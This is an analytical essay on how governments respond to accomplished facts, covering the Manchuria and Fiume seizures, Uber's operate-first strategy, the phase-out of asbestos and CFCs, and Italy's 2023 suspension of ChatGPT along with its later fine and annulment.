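Japan ran a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and stationed about 10,400 troops there, known as the Kwantung Army. Under the constitution the army answered to the emperor, not the cabinet, which relied mainly on the army for news from the region. Rumours of a plot reached Tokyo anyway, and in September 1931 the War Ministry sent a general to stop it. Anderson describes how an accomplice at army headquarters warned the plotters, who brought their attack forward to the day the general arrived. One of the plotters took him to a restaurant, where he eventually passed out. A few hours later the army set off an explosion on its own railway, blamed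 Chinese troops and began the invasion.

The cabinet ordered the army to go no further. It feared war with the Soviet Union and economic sanctions, when trade was equal to about 35% of the economy. The army continued, and neither war nor sanctions followed. The Chinese commander in Manchuria had told his troops not to resist, the Soviet government proposed a non-aggression pact, and Britain and the United States did little. At home, the press and public supported the invasion, and a group of officers planned to kill the prime minister in a coup. The cabinet fell in December. The next cabinet accepted the conquest, and in March 1932 Manchuria became a Japanese puppet state.

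Anderson argues that resistance in Tokyo weakened as the outside risk faded, and the timing fits. But the day after the invasion began, the prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijiro, had said that he was powerless to restrain the army. He might not have been able to reverse the conquest even if the Soviet Union had threatened war, so Manchuria is weaker evidence than Fiume of what makes a government accept a fait accompli.

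After the First World War, Italian, British, French and American troops jointly occupied the Adriatic port of Fiume (now Rijeka, in Croatia). Many Italians thought their country had earned the city. In September 1919 the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio set out to take it with 186 soldiers and arrived with at least 2,000, because many of the troops ordered to stop him joined him instead. The Italian prime minister, Francesco Nitti, faced a hostile press, a disloyal army and rumours that assassins were coming from Fiume to kill him.

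Nitti still refused to accept the city. President Woodrow Wilson insisted that it become independent, and Italy, which owed its allies the equivalent of $3.5 billion, depended on American credit. Nitti blockaded Fiume, eased the blockade within days to avoid a backlash, and called an election, in which the nationalists won only a handful of seats. D'Annunzio governed badly and brutally, and his popularity declined. In November 1920 a new prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, signed a treaty that made Fiume a free state. He sent in the army and navy on Christmas Eve, when fewer people would be following the news. D'Annunzio left after a few dozen casualties and two shells fired at his palace.

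Of these four cases, Fiume is the best evidence that outside risk can outweigh strong pressure at home. Delay also helped the government, probably because most people in Italy didn't rely on Fiume and could lose interest in it. A regulator can't expect people to lose interest in a product they use at work. Even a long occupation could end in withdrawal, as when Russia returned the Ili region to China in 1881, after nearly a decade, because it feared a war. Altman found, however, that land still held when a dispute ended usually remained in the same hands ten years after the seizure.

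Neither Japan nor Italy punished the men responsible. Ishiwara Kanji, the main planner of the Manchurian invasion, received a medal and an early promotion, and D'Annunzio retired to a house on Lake Garda at the government's expense. Inukai Tsuyoshi, the prime minister who had gone along with the conquest of Manchuria, wrote to a senior army official in February 1932 that he worried officers might make a habit of acting together, believing their superiors would approve everything afterwards. That May, young officers who opposed his attempts to control the military killed him at his residence.

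## Uber: operating first and changing the law afterwards

Uber runs a phone app that connects passengers with drivers, most of whom use their own cars. It began service in San Francisco in June 2010, when most large American cities required taxi permits and limited the number of taxis. Uber argued that it was a technology company and did not apply for taxi permits. It ignored an order to stop from San Francisco's transit regulators. By late 2017 it operated in more than 700 cities in 84 countries.

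Uber is an unusually clear case of a deliberate fait accompli because its managers, like Rivière in Tonkin, were frank in private about what they were doing.

### A business plan that depends on changing the law

Pollman and Barry named the strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). A regulatory entrepreneur is a company for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Ordinary corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal, as when carmakers fight fuel-efficiency rules. The strategy doesn't always require breaking rules. Tesla fits the definition because it hired lobbyists to change state laws that stopped carmakers from selling directly to buyers.

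Companies that operate first usually start in a legal grey area, or create one by arguing that lawmakers could not have had their service in mind because it did not exist yet. They then try to grow "too big to ban", often by selling below cost. Uber at one point cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid drivers the difference. When officials finally object, the company asks its users to lobby them. Pollman and Barry note that the company does not need a new law to succeed, because a credible promise not to enforce the old one works just as well.

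The approach suits apps particularly well because they can add users quickly and contact them on the day of a vote. A company that knows where its users live can also direct their complaints to the right politician. The penalty for breaking the law matters too. A company can treat fines as a business expense, as Uber did when it paid its Paris drivers' fines, but managers take the risk of prison more seriously. In some American states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and mobile payment companies have been more cautious as a result.

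### Launching, evading inspectors and lobbying

In 2014 Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating in the state. Uber sent its customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him within days. It also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers, and some weeks later the state gave the company a temporary permit.

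Uber used the same method in July 2015 against Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, who wanted to limit the number of its cars. It added a "de Blasio" button to the app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a ride and directed them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes Uber as a surrogate for riders and drivers, who had no political organisation of their own. Uber mobilised them to support rules acceptable to the company, which were not always the rules drivers would have chosen.

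When inspectors tried to collect evidence, Uber used a software tool called Greyball to identify them and stop them from booking rides. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber launched in Portland, Oregon, without permits in December 2014 and used Greyball there until the city approved the service in April 2015. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that 16 of the 17 accounts Uber had tagged belonged to government officials. Portland did not fine Uber, but according to Mobility Lab, a transport research organisation, news of the deception effectively killed a bill that would have legalised ride-hailing across Oregon and overridden Portland's rules. The state legislature was considering the bill when the New York Times revealed Greyball in March 2017.

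In July 2022, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published the Uber Files, a leak of internal documents from 2013 to 2017. The documents show that Uber cut its office computers off from company servers during official raids in six countries, and that it proposed to spend $90 million on lobbying and related work in 2016. When a consultant preparing the launch in Poland asked for guidance, Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe replied that there were no real case studies, because Uber simply launched and then dealt with the regulatory and legal trouble. The head of global communications told a colleague that the company was just illegal. Uber has admitted mistakes in this period and says it changed how it operates after 2017, when its founder, Travis Kalanick, resigned as chief executive. Kalanick's spokeswoman denies that he authorised any obstruction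 of justice.

US states soon changed their laws to fit the service. Colorado passed the first state law authorising ride-hailing companies in 2014, and by June 2017, 48 states had legislation of some kind, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. By August 2017, 33 states had explicitly overridden local rules on ride-hailing, and another seven had done so in part. Austin, for example, required fingerprint checks for drivers, and in 2016 Uber and its rival Lyft left the city in protest. They returned the next year, after the Texas legislature had nullified the local rules.

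### Countries that stopped the service

Uber did worse in Europe with UberPop, a cheap service whose drivers had no commercial licence. Uber launched it in Berlin in April 2014, and local taxi companies sued immediately. It launched in Hamburg in July, and a court there issued an injunction within days. Another court banned the service nationwide in September, and a Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015.

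Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, argues that this speed kept Uber from building a large group of loyal users like the one that defended it in New York, because few drivers signed up and passengers had long waits, even in Munich. Uber later expanded again in Germany by working with licensed hire-car firms.

France took longer and used criminal law. Police detained two Uber executives at the end of June 2015, after violent protests by taxi drivers, and Uber suspended UberPop a few days later. In the leaked messages, Emmanuel Macron, then the economy minister, told Kalanick that the interior minister had accepted a "deal" and that Macron would amend the law. Uber denies that there was a deal and says it suspended the service because of the violence. In Sweden, where the main complaint was that drivers were avoiding tax, Uber ended UberPop in May 2016 and kept its service with licensed drivers.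 The unlicensed service ended in all three countries, but Uber continued to operate there.

Hungary and Denmark went further. Hungary passed a law in 2016 that let the authorities block the websites and apps of unlicensed dispatch services, and Uber left that July. Denmark passed a law requiring taximeters and seat sensors, and Uber left in April 2017. Uber said it had about 2,000 drivers and 300,000 riders in Denmark at the time, but having roughly one Dane in twenty as a user did not protect it from the law. Danish courts also fined drivers for carrying passengers illegally. Uber returned to Hungary in 2024 and to Denmark in 2025, both times by partnering with a local taxi company and using licensed drivers.

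Transport for London, the city's transport authority, twice refused to renew Uber's licence, but the service never stopped because the law let the company operate while it appealed. In the first refusal, in September 2017, the authority decided that Uber was not "fit and proper" to hold a licence, citing its handling of serious crimes and driver checks, and its explanation of Greyball. Uber's petition against the decision gathered 500,000 signatures within hours. In June 2018 a magistrate gave the company a 15-month licence after it had changed its management and reporting practices. The authority refused again in November 2019 because unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber tightened its identity checks and won an 18-month licence on appeal in 2020, and in 2022 the authority itself granted one for two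 and a half years.

The London refusals did not remove Uber, but they worked much better than threats to recover seized land, because they led the company to make changes it had not made before. Short licences also preserved some option value, since Uber had to show every year or two that it still deserved a licence.

### The status of drivers

Many of the laws that let Uber operate also dealt with its drivers' legal status. According to OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation*, North Dakota's law provides that a ride-hailing company does not control or manage its drivers unless the parties agree otherwise in a written contract. Such clauses make it easier for the company to treat drivers as independent contractors, who in the United States generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid sick leave. A government that legalizes a product may therefore also settle other questions,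 such as workers' rights, in the company's favor.

California tried to reopen the question in 2019 with AB5, a law that presumes a worker is an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent trade. Uber did not reclassify its drivers. When a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply in August 2020, both said they would have to suspend service in the state, and an appeal court postponed the order hours before the suspension was due to begin.

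Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies also put their own law, Proposition 22, to a public vote. They spent more than $200 million on the campaign, and about 59% of voters approved the measure in November 2020. It keeps drivers as contractors, as the companies wanted, but gives them benefits that the companies had not offered before AB5. Drivers get a minimum rate of pay for the time they spend on trips and, if they work enough hours, money towards health insurance. The California Supreme Court upheld the law in 2024.

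British drivers won more through the courts. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the drivers who had sued Uber were "workers", a category between employee and self-employed that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The judges pointed to the company's control over fares, contract terms and how drivers did the job. Within a month Uber said it would treat all of its more than 70,000 British drivers as workers. By then it had operated in London for almost nine years, and passengers lost nothing except perhaps some cheap fares. The ruling is a good example of how liability and conditions can still be imposed on a service when people depend on it so much that recalling it would be very difficult.

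### The case for Uber

Uber's defenders argue that the rules it broke mainly protected taxi owners. New York's medallions, the permits needed to run a yellow taxi, support this argument. A medallion cost about $1.3 million in 2014. At 5% interest, a buyer would need to make about $65,000 a year from the permit alone to justify that price. Passengers and drivers were paying for a shortage the city had created. Two years later, after Uber had added thousands of cars, a medallion cost about $250,000. The extra cars were good for passengers, but some of the losses fell on drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy a medallion.

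Passengers had other complaints about taxis. People interviewed in Washington DC for Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town* described the city's taxis as resistant to change and racist in whom they would pick up.

The best-known estimate of what consumers gained comes from a 2016 paper by Peter Cohen and colleagues, a team of economists that included Uber employees. They studied almost 50 million searches for rides on UberX, the company's cheap American service. Because Uber rounded its surge prices up or down, people searching in almost identical conditions saw different fares, and the economists could measure how many gave up when the fare was higher. They estimated that American riders got about $6.8 billion more in value from UberX in 2015 than they paid, or around $1.60 of extra value for every dollar they spent.

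That is a large benefit, but it is not the net benefit to society. It leaves out traffic and taxi owners' losses, and investors paid for part of it, since Uber lost more than $20 billion over its first decade or so. The economists also studied people who already had the app, so the figure probably includes some of the switching cost S from the earlier inequality as well as the benefit B.

Pollman and Barry think regulatory entrepreneurs can help remove laws that benefit a small, organised group at everyone else's expense, because an app makes it easy for the public to complain. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) also argues that the tactic offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. This defence is strongest when the rule being broken limits the number of taxis, and much weaker when it concerns insurance, tax or safety. It does not excuse Greyball, which hid from officials the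 information they needed to judge the service.

### Why some places accepted Uber and others did not

Thelen attributes the difference to which groups claimed to represent the public in each country. The strictness of earlier taxi regulation does not explain it, since the United States and Germany both had strict rules. In American cities Uber presented itself as the champion of consumers against a taxi monopoly, and one Washington policymaker told researchers writing in Dissent that the company had made his colleagues look like dinosaurs. In Germany national taxi associations took the dispute straight to court, where petitions counted for little, and allied with transport officials to defend the law. In Sweden unions and tax authorities appealed to people as taxpayers, who had to cover any tax that drivers failed to pay.

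Existing rules did matter within the United States. In *City Power in the Age of Silicon Valley*, Wolf (2022) found that almost half of the large cities he studied failed to regulate Uber. The cities that did regulate it tended to have stronger taxi rules already and to have faced protests by drivers. Strict rules probably help only where someone is ready to enforce them.

Wolf also found that cities Uber entered later responded more strongly. This partly answers the Collingridge dilemma, because those cities could learn about the harms from places where Uber already operated, before many of their own residents relied on it.

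Most riders had a low switching cost because going back to a taxi requires no retraining. Uber's main protection was the political cost, P, which can fall as well as rise. New York gave up on its limit in 2015, but in August 2018 it stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars and authorised minimum pay for drivers, even though more people were using the service by then. In *We Break It, You Buy It* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2022), Wolf credits the change to a taxi drivers' union that had begun to organise Uber drivers as well, growing concern about traffic, and public distress at the suicides of nine drivers. The 2018 limit left existing cars on the road, so few riders had a reason to fight it.

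Companies may continue to resist after a rule is in place, which Valdez (2022) calls "contentious compliance" in *The politics of Uber*. The UK Supreme Court ruled that drivers' working time included the time they spent logged in and waiting for passengers. A month later, Uber began to pay the minimum wage, but only for the time after a driver had accepted a trip.

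## Asbestos and CFCs: withdrawing chemicals already in use

The companies that sold asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) built their markets when hardly any rules covered either product, whereas Uber's managers knew which rules they were breaking. Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists heat and corrosion, and Americans used it in brakes, pipes, roofing, floor tiles and insulation. CFCs are synthetic gases that chemists developed around 1930 to replace poisonous refrigerants, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam.

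Breathing asbestos dust can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, usually decades later. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Letters that came out in later lawsuits show that some asbestos executives agreed in the 1930s to keep quiet about their workers' lung disease, whereas nobody suspected CFCs of doing harm for more than forty years. Yet wealthy countries stopped making CFCs for all but a few uses within nine years of agreeing to cut them, while an American ban on asbestos, which officials began preparing in 1979, mostly failed in court.

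### How US law treated existing chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to review new chemicals and restrict old ones. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, about 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when these reviews began in 1979. Companies could keep selling them without a review.

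This is an example of grandfathering, which means exempting products already on the market from a new rule or giving them longer to comply. The EU AI Act does this for some AI systems already on sale. The review of new chemicals was not very demanding, since companies did not have to submit safety tests, but it let the EPA act before anyone relied on the product.

To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. It could not even order a company to test a chemical until it had some evidence of risk or of heavy production and exposure. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals.

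The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose studies estimate a product's harm at between 60 and 140 units and its benefit at 80. A maker who has to prove that the benefit is larger before selling the product will fail, because the harm could be 140, and the product stays off the market. But if the regulator has to prove that the harm is larger before banning it, the product stays on sale, because the harm could be only 60. The burden of proof therefore protects whoever sells first even if users could easily give the product up, and it adds to any protection from switching costs.

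### The 1989 ban and why the court overturned it

The EPA spent ten years on asbestos, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in July 1989 banned most products that contained it. The ban took effect in three stages, timed partly by how soon substitutes would be ready. Manufacturers had to stop producing asbestos clothing and floor materials in 1990, most brakes for new vehicles in 1993, and replacement brakes, cement pipe and shingles in 1996. At each stage they could sell existing stocks for another year, and they could apply for an exemption if no substitute appeared.

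Manufacturers challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which overturned most of it in October 1991. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that the EPA could use the 1976 act against it. He mainly objected that the agency had compared only two situations, no further regulation and no asbestos. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. Smith held that the EPA should have started with the mildest remedy in the act and worked upwards, estimating the costs and benefits of measures such as warning labels and workplace controls before turning to a ban.

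A ban that does more good than harm can fail this test, because a workplace rule might remove most of the harm and keep the product's benefits. Smith had a reasonable point, and the manufacturers argued that stricter controls could cut workers' exposure to asbestos from brakes by up to 90%. But the EPA had to produce evidence for every milder option as well as for the ban.

The court also objected to the cost. The EPA estimated that the whole ban would save 202 lives by 2000 and cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $4 million per life. The cost per life varied widely by product. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, and banning shingles would save a third of a life for at least $23 million. The EPA replied that the ban would save many more lives after 2000, but it had not estimated how many, and Smith would not let it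 use unquantified benefits to justify any cost. That criticism was fair, though an estimate covering more years would have strengthened the case for a ban, because people die from asbestos decades after exposure.

The EPA expected nearly three-quarters of the lives saved to come from banning asbestos in brakes and similar products. Most new vehicles already came with asbestos-free disc brakes, and Smith wrote that a ban for new vehicles appeared reasonable. A ban on replacement brakes was harder to justify, because older cars had braking systems designed around asbestos, and a study the EPA had commissioned warned that substitutes might be less safe. The EPA had not worked out whether worse brakes would kill more people than asbestos did. It had also declined to assess the cancer risk of substitutes such as PVC pipe.

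The court still let the EPA ban future uses of asbestos, along with products that companies had stopped making before the rule. Smith rejected the argument that the agency could not weigh the costs and benefits of products that did not yet exist. The EPA could therefore ban a new asbestos product without the product-by-product evidence it needed to ban one already on the market, even though both contained the same fibre.

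The EPA later asked the judges whether the ban still covered products that manufacturers had stopped making only because its first stage took effect in 1990. The judges answered that it did not cover any product still being made on 12 July 1989, the day the EPA issued the rule, so companies that had already complied could resume production. According to the EPA, the 1989 rule now bans only new uses and a few specific products, including flooring felt and some kinds of paper.

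The court had sent the rule back for more work, and the EPA could have tried again with a narrower ban on brakes for new vehicles. Rothschild (2024) writes that the agency never again tried to prohibit a chemical under the 1976 act before Congress rewrote the law. In more than thirty years, the agency had restricted the production or use of five chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009).

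Asbestos mostly disappeared from American products anyway, in large part because of lawsuits. Consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 1,000 in 2010. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for an insulation worker in the case that opened the modern era of asbestos litigation (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). Thousands of claims followed, and the largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Liability reduced asbestos use where the ban had failed, but only after people fell ill, and courts rarely compensate someone for a risk alone.

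### The 2016 reform and the 2024 rule

Congress amended the act in 2016. It removed the words "least burdensome", told the EPA to judge whether a risk was unreasonable without considering costs, and required it to review existing chemicals and restrict the dangerous ones. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since the reform.

In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that American companies were still known to import. The rule covers replacement brakes, several kinds of gasket and the asbestos filters, called diaphragms, that some plants use to make chlorine. It again gave existing users extra time. A chlorine company converting several plants has up to twelve years to finish, and many chemical plants can keep using asbestos gaskets already installed until they wear out.

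The Trump administration asked the Fifth Circuit in June 2025 to pause the resulting lawsuits while the EPA reconsidered parts of the rule. Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers* (2025) reported that the changes could take two and a half years. The EPA abandoned the plan in July.

On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge to the rule, both from chemical companies that thought it too strict and from unions and health groups that thought it too weak. Engelhardt (2026) held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them, and did not consider whether the rule was lawful. The ban therefore stands, and companies must continue phasing out asbestos.

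In May, the chemical industry coalition withdrew one of its three arguments in the asbestos lawsuit because the affected companies were already meeting the requirement and would no longer benefit from winning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026). A ban can also become a fait accompli, because a company that has paid to convert a plant has less to gain from getting the old rule back.

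The EPA's burden of proof is lighter than in 1991 but still heavy. In September 2026 another panel of the same court struck down the agency's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses after judging the chemical as a whole, and that the judges required it to prove an unreasonable risk for each use. They also rejected its assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Those objections could have caused trouble for the asbestos rule if any challenger had got past the first stage.

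### How governments withdrew CFCs

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in *Nature* that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. Companies made about 800,000 tonnes of the two most common CFCs that year, roughly half in the United States, and spray cans were the largest use. Molina and Rowland based their warning on theory and laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

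Many American consumers stopped buying aerosol sprays containing CFCs, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols, exempting essential products such as asthma inhalers. World CFC production fell for a few years, then recovered as companies used more CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1980 the EPA proposed limiting these uses, but it let the plan lapse after Ronald Reagan became president. At about the same time, DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes because they would cost more and nobody had to buy them.

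British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year DuPont endorsed international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for freezing CFC use at 1986 levels and then halving it by 1998. The strongest evidence that CFCs caused the hole came from research flights whose results appeared two weeks after the signing.

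The signatories tightened the deadlines as the science and the substitutes improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996 for developed countries. Developing countries had until 2010. World CFC consumption fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001.

Having few producers made this easier. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but earned only about 2% of its revenue from them, and it had the laboratories to develop replacements. A ban could even help DuPont by forcing customers to buy a more expensive product that small rivals could not make. Asbestos companies could not expect to benefit in this way. One party in the 1991 case, a Canadian firm that ran an asbestos mine, could not easily switch to making PVC pipe.

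The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers and customers. Richer members set up a fund to pay for poorer ones to switch away from CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

The CFC deadlines applied to production, so most users could keep their old refrigerators for a time, and repair shops could refill them with recycled gas. This kept the cost of switching low. New York's 2018 limit on new ride-hailing licences likewise left existing cars on the road. Governments could also ask for exemptions for essential uses, and the last American inhalers containing CFCs stayed on sale until the end of 2013.

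Some producers violated the CFC ban. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Regulators can find a hidden factory by measuring the gas in the air and then close it, which is one reason the ban has held.

### What substitutes explain

The usual explanation for the success with CFCs is that industry had substitutes to sell. The 1978 spray-can ban supports this. The EPA issued its part of the ban under the same section of the 1976 act that it later used for asbestos, with the same "least burdensome" wording, and the ban remained in force. Other propellants were cheap and already on sale, and the agency had limited itself to one kind of product. The EPA made no progress in 1980 on refrigeration, where there was no cheap replacement.

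The history of asbestos shows that having substitutes is not enough to get a chemical withdrawn. Makers of new cars had largely switched to asbestos-free brakes by 1991, but the court still overturned the ban on asbestos brakes because, Judge Smith wrote, the EPA had not ruled out milder measures or studied the toxicity of the substitutes. Chlorine makers could have used asbestos-free membranes from the 1970s, but many American plants kept their old equipment until the 2024 rule.

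Europe had much the same substitutes as the United States but reached a different result. France banned asbestos from 1997, and the European Union banned nearly all remaining uses from 2005. Canada, which exported chrysotile, complained to the World Trade Organization that France could have relied on controlled use instead. A similar argument had succeeded before the American court in New Orleans, which ruled that Congress did not intend the EPA to aim for zero risk. Canada lost in 2001 because the WTO's judges let France decide how much risk to accept, and controlled use would not eliminate the risk, as France had chosen to do.

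The burden of proof also affects whether anyone develops a substitute. DuPont's research into substitutes slowed when regulation looked unlikely and resumed when it looked likely. If regulators can act only once a replacement exists, companies have a reason not to look for one. Smith agreed that a ban can lead to innovation, but he required a stronger case from the EPA when no substitute was yet available.

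The difference is clearest in the exemptions, where the Montreal Protocol succeeded with an arrangement that the court had refused to accept for asbestos. Under the protocol, a government that wanted to keep a use of CFCs had to show that it was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, and that no feasible alternative existed. The 1989 asbestos rule had a similar provision, which the EPA argued would protect any company that could not find a substitute. Smith replied that the provision put the burden on the company, and that the EPA could not use it to avoid proving its own case.

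The harms also differed in size, which limits what the comparison can prove. American officials in 1987 valued the benefits of protecting the ozone layer in trillions of dollars and the cost in tens of billions, while the EPA expected its asbestos ban to save about 200 lives by 2000. With benefits so far above costs, regulators could probably have met a heavier burden of proof for CFCs. But the CFC estimates depended on forecasts of skin cancer decades ahead, and the EPA had not counted such distant benefits for asbestos.

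Smith's worry about substitutes was justified for CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced them in many refrigerators, do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments phased out CFCs by treaty without waiting for a better substitute, and in 2016 they agreed to amend the same treaty to phase down hydrofluorocarbons.

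## Chatbots switched off by governments: Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can stop supplying it in an evening, whereas chemical companies took years to give up CFCs and asbestos, partly because they and their customers had equipment to convert. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy in the spring of 2023, and Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide on 12 June 2026. Both companies were responding to government orders, and both agreed to conditions and restored access within about a month.

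### Italy's order against ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" and began selling subscriptions two months later. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment card numbers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about the bug in the press and opened an inquiry.

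Ten days later the authority's president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision in the same case, lists reasons that went well beyond the bug. The authority suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was using their data, had no legal basis for training models on it, and ran a service that gave false information about real people. OpenAI also did nothing to check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13. The order did not require OpenAI to close ChatGPT, but a chatbot can hardly run without processing what its users type. According to IRIS Merlin, a European legal information service, OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate.

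OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April and then asked it in writing to lift the order. On 11 April the authority agreed to lift it if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists these and two more that OpenAI could meet later. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven, and ChatGPT was back in Italy that day.

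### What changed in ChatGPT

OpenAI published a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data and linked to it from the home page and the sign-up page. Users got a form to keep their chats out of training, and Europeans got another to object to the use of their data or have it deleted. OpenAI named "legitimate interest", which does not require people's consent, as its legal basis for training. New users had to enter a date of birth, and the site turned away anyone who gave an age under 13.

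The authority had ordered an age check that kept out everyone who gave an age under 18, but OpenAI let in users aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed. The authority had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves, or to have the data deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI offered deletion and said it was still researching correction.

The conditions gave the authority some control over what OpenAI would do next, but none required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the models behind ChatGPT, which had already been trained on the disputed data. To that extent, the authority accepted the completed training as a fait accompli.

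OpenAI had more trouble meeting the two later conditions. It was supposed to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, and to agree the content with the authority first. On that day, two newspapers carried OpenAI's adverts and one of them also published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer. The authority objected strongly because OpenAI had not consulted it. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, which the authority thought unlikely to reach enough people. For age verification, OpenAI submitted a list of options on time and in September chose an outside firm that can estimate a user's age from a selfie.

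The authority probably had the most bargaining power while ChatGPT was switched off. But the later conditions were also harder to meet, and OpenAI pointed out that European regulators had no common position on how to verify ages.

### The fine and its annulment

In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had not reported the March 2023 breach, identified a legal basis before training its models, given people enough information, checked users' ages or run the campaign properly. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

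The Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Judge Damiana Colla did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's data protection rules, the authority in the country where a company has its main office leads cases that cross borders. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it in February 2024, when the Italian case was already under way. Colla ruled that the Italian authority should have handed the case to Ireland at that point. The authority argued that the violations were already complete by then, but she replied that jurisdiction could not depend on how a regulator classified each violation. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled decision had been the only final one of its kind in Europe.

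Suspension therefore worked better in Italy than liability did. The suspension changed the product within a month, while the fine took more than a year and a half and came to nothing. The fine failed because OpenAI had opened an office in another country, not because users depended on ChatGPT. Colla noted that the rules still let any national authority take urgent temporary measures, so Italy could probably suspend a chatbot again even if it could not fine the maker. The authority had already restricted data processing again in early 2025, this time by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads in a few days (Garante Privacy, 2026).

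### What Italians lost during the ban

Economists have used the ban to estimate how much ChatGPT helped people at work, and their results conflict. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose.

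A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 users. They found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, though these programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. Before the ban, they may have been spending a lot of time on answers they could not recognise as wrong.

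Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, looked at four months of activity by 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian programmers' output by 6.4%, and that beginners lost the most. The two studies may disagree because Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only four working days on each side of the ban. Neither study measures the effect of a ban on all AI tools, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

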